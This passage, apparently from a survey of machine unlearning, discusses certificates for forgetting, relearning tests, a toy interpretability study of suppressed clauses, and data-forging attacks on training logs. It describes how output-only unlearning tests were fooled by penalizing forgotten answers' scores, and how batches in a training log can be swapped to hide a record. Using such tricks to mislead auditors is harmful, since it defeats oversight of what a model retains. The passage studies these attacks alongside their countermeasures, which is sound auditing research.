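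They first examined a common standard, that an unlearned model's predictions match the reference model's on the wordings used in training. On new paraphrases, the models that met this standard had a loss on the facts they were meant to forget that was 2.82 nats below the level for facts never learned, so they had kept some of the knowledge.

This gap is in the opposite direction from Kaleem's log-probability result, although Kaleem cites it as independent confirmation. Kaleem's unlearned models made the answers too improbable, while these left them too probable. The paper that reports the gap also shows that gradient ascent and NPO could push the loss on forgotten facts far above the reference's, which does support Kaleem's result.

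Yang and Yeung's first certificate required a model to pass a screen for leftover knowledge and to have a loss of at most 0.5 nats on the facts to be kept. It also required that, after relearning the forgotten facts, the model make nearly the same predictions on other text as the original model did before unlearning. Only 3 of the 820 models met all three requirements.

The researchers then ran the same test on the reference models, and only 1 of 45 passed. Even the original models, which had never undergone unlearning, met the limit on retained facts in only 4 cases. The thresholds were too strict for models of this kind. Without the reference models, the researchers might have blamed the unlearning methods.

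The screen for leftover knowledge worked much better. It subtracts the base model's loss, which reflects no training on the facts, from the tested model's loss on each forgotten fact and on similar facts that no model ever saw. If the differences are significantly lower for the forgotten facts, some knowledge remains and the screen rejects the model. On test wordings reserved for a final check, it rejected the original model in all 45 cases and accepted the reference in 44.

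Such a screen also needs enough facts. With m forgotten facts and n facts never seen, the smallest p-value that this kind of ranking test can give is

1 / C(m + n, m)

where C(m + n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from m + n. With four of each, this is 1/70, or about 0.014. But Yang and Yeung were screening up to 20 models at once, so a rejection required a p-value of at most 0.05/20, or 0.0025. The screen therefore couldn't reject any model, however much it remembered. With 16 unseen facts, the smallest p-value is 1/4,845, and the screen rejected 498 of the 820 models. For a single forgotten phone number, m is 1 and the formula gives 1/(n + 1), the same error rate as ranking a canary against n decoys.

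Passing the screen doesn't prove removal. Of the 322 models that passed, only 28% were statistically equivalent to a model that never learned the facts, allowing for normal differences between retraining runs. Yang and Yeung also designed a stricter certificate, which 38 models met. But its thresholds come from reference models, so the certificate can't replace those models.

Yang and Yeung then tried to fool their tests with the original model, which still had all its knowledge, by subtracting 10 from its score for each token of an answer it was supposed to have forgotten. In 12 of the 45 cases, this model passed every test that relied only on outputs. A developer could presumably also defeat Kaleem's log-probability test by choosing a penalty that lowers the log-probability to the reference's level. Yang and Yeung note that a relearning test or access to the weights would expose the trick.

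They also prove that no certificate of this kind can settle some cases. Two situations can look identical to an auditor who sees the unlearned models' losses and round-trip results and the original model's losses on unseen facts. In the first, a model can infer the forgotten fact from the retained data, so the reference model would answer fairly well. In the second, it can't, so the reference model could only guess. The right amount of forgetting is different, but any rule based on what the auditor sees must choose the same model in both situations, so it will be wrong in one.

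TOFU is a real example. Its reference model has a loss of about 8 on new questions but only about 0.5 to 2 on comparable forgotten ones, because the style of the other answers makes the forgotten answers partly predictable. The screen therefore rejected every unlearned model in all three runs. The same problem would arise with a novel that reviews and fan sites quote at length. The proof covers only auditors with this limited evidence, so access to the weights or the training process might still help.

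A certificate issued for one model may not hold for another either. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) trained models on the same three types of response in six different orders, then made them unlearn one wording of a response. That wording became less probable with all six orders, but equivalent wordings also became less probable with only two of them. How deeply a method makes a model forget can therefore depend on training done long before the deletion request.

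### Networks whose weights people can read

In very small networks, researchers can check for stored content directly. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, used two-layer networks that learn logical formulas such as

(x₆ and x₁₅ and x₁₁ and x₁₀) or (x₉ and x₃ and x₀ and x₇)

The network receives a true or false value for each variable and must output yes if every variable in at least one clause is true. Each clause stands in for a stored fact. After training, the clauses are visible in the first layer's weights, because some neurons have large positive weights on exactly the variables of one clause. Other neurons have the opposite role of preventing false positives.

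The researchers applied unlearning to one clause until the network no longer recognized it but still recognized the others. They used gradient ascent, subtraction of a task vector (the weight change from extra training on the clause), and distillation into a student network that never saw the clause. They then fine-tuned each network until it recognized the clause 80% of the time, or for at most 60 passes over the data.

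| Method | Cosine distance from the original clause weights | Passes needed, examples of the clause | Passes needed, other clauses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000–0.002 | 7 | 37 (succeeded in 46% of runs) |
| Task vector | 0.004–0.017 | 10 | 14 (succeeded in 83% of runs) |
| Distillation | 0.989–1.013 | 17 | Never succeeded |

Cosine distance is one minus cosine similarity, so 0 means the direction of the weights is unchanged. After gradient ascent, the clause had disappeared from the network's answers, but its weights had hardly changed direction, so inspecting them reveals that the clause was only suppressed.

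Fine-tuning on other clauses often brought the missing one back, even though the data contained no example of it. The researchers found that during recovery the weights almost exactly retraced the path they had taken during unlearning, which random drift wouldn't cause. The clauses seem to share enough structure that training on some of them pulls the weights back toward their original values.

Distillation gave the best result, since the student's weights bear no resemblance to the original clause. In contrast, Rupa and Andy's distilled model started from the weights that held the secrets, and a probe could still detect a trace. But removal may not be the only reason the distilled networks were slow to relearn the clause. They relearned it in 17 passes when trained only on its own examples, but failed to relearn it within 60 passes when the data included all the clauses. They may have had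 difficulty learning any additional clause, whether or not the original network had known it.

Nobody can read the weights of a large language model this way, so we can't check these results directly at that scale. But they show that the suppression that researchers infer from relearning tests on language models can occur.

### The same weights with or without a record

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that training can produce the same weights with or without a given record. In that case, even a perfect reading of the weights couldn't prove whether the model was trained on that record.

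Their argument starts from how training works. At each step, the developer takes a batch of examples, calculates how each one would change the weights, and applies the average of those changes. A different batch with nearly the same average would lead to nearly the same weights. If σ² measures how much the changes vary between examples and b is the batch size, then the chance that a batch's average is at least ε away from the overall average is at most

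σ² / (bε²)

For large batches this chance is small, so most batches have nearly the same effect. A developer can therefore replace every batch in the training log that contains the disputed record with one that doesn't. The saved weights are unchanged, but according to the log, the model was never trained on the record. Thudi and colleagues call this forging. In a test on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, with batches of 1,000 images, the forged batches led to weights within about 10⁻⁶ of the recorded ones.

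An inspector might catch this forgery. Repeating a training step on different hardware gives slightly different weights, but *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) found that the errors from known forging methods are often several orders of magnitude larger than this noise. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) concludes that a randomly chosen example is extremely unlikely to work as a forgery unless someone has engineered the data for that purpose.

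The forged log also doesn't show that training on the forged batches would produce the saved model. An inspector checks each step starting from the saved weights, so small errors never add up. In a full training run they could, and the result might differ from the saved model. This matters for memorized text because a single phone number may change each step only slightly but leave a clear trace after many passes.

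If the argument holds, no examination of the finished weights can prove that a developer never used a record. This includes tests with probes and sparse features, which depend only on the weights and the input text. Researchers can still test what a model contains, because models with identical weights store the same content, including any extractable phone number, even if their training sets differed.

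Thudi and colleagues conclude that a developer can demonstrate unlearning only by giving outsiders an auditable record that it followed a suitable procedure. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes doing this with zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer prove that it ran a computation correctly without revealing the data. It also adds defenses against two known forging methods. But even a valid proof that the developer retrained without a document wouldn't show that the model no longer stores the document's text, because the retained data may include another copy.
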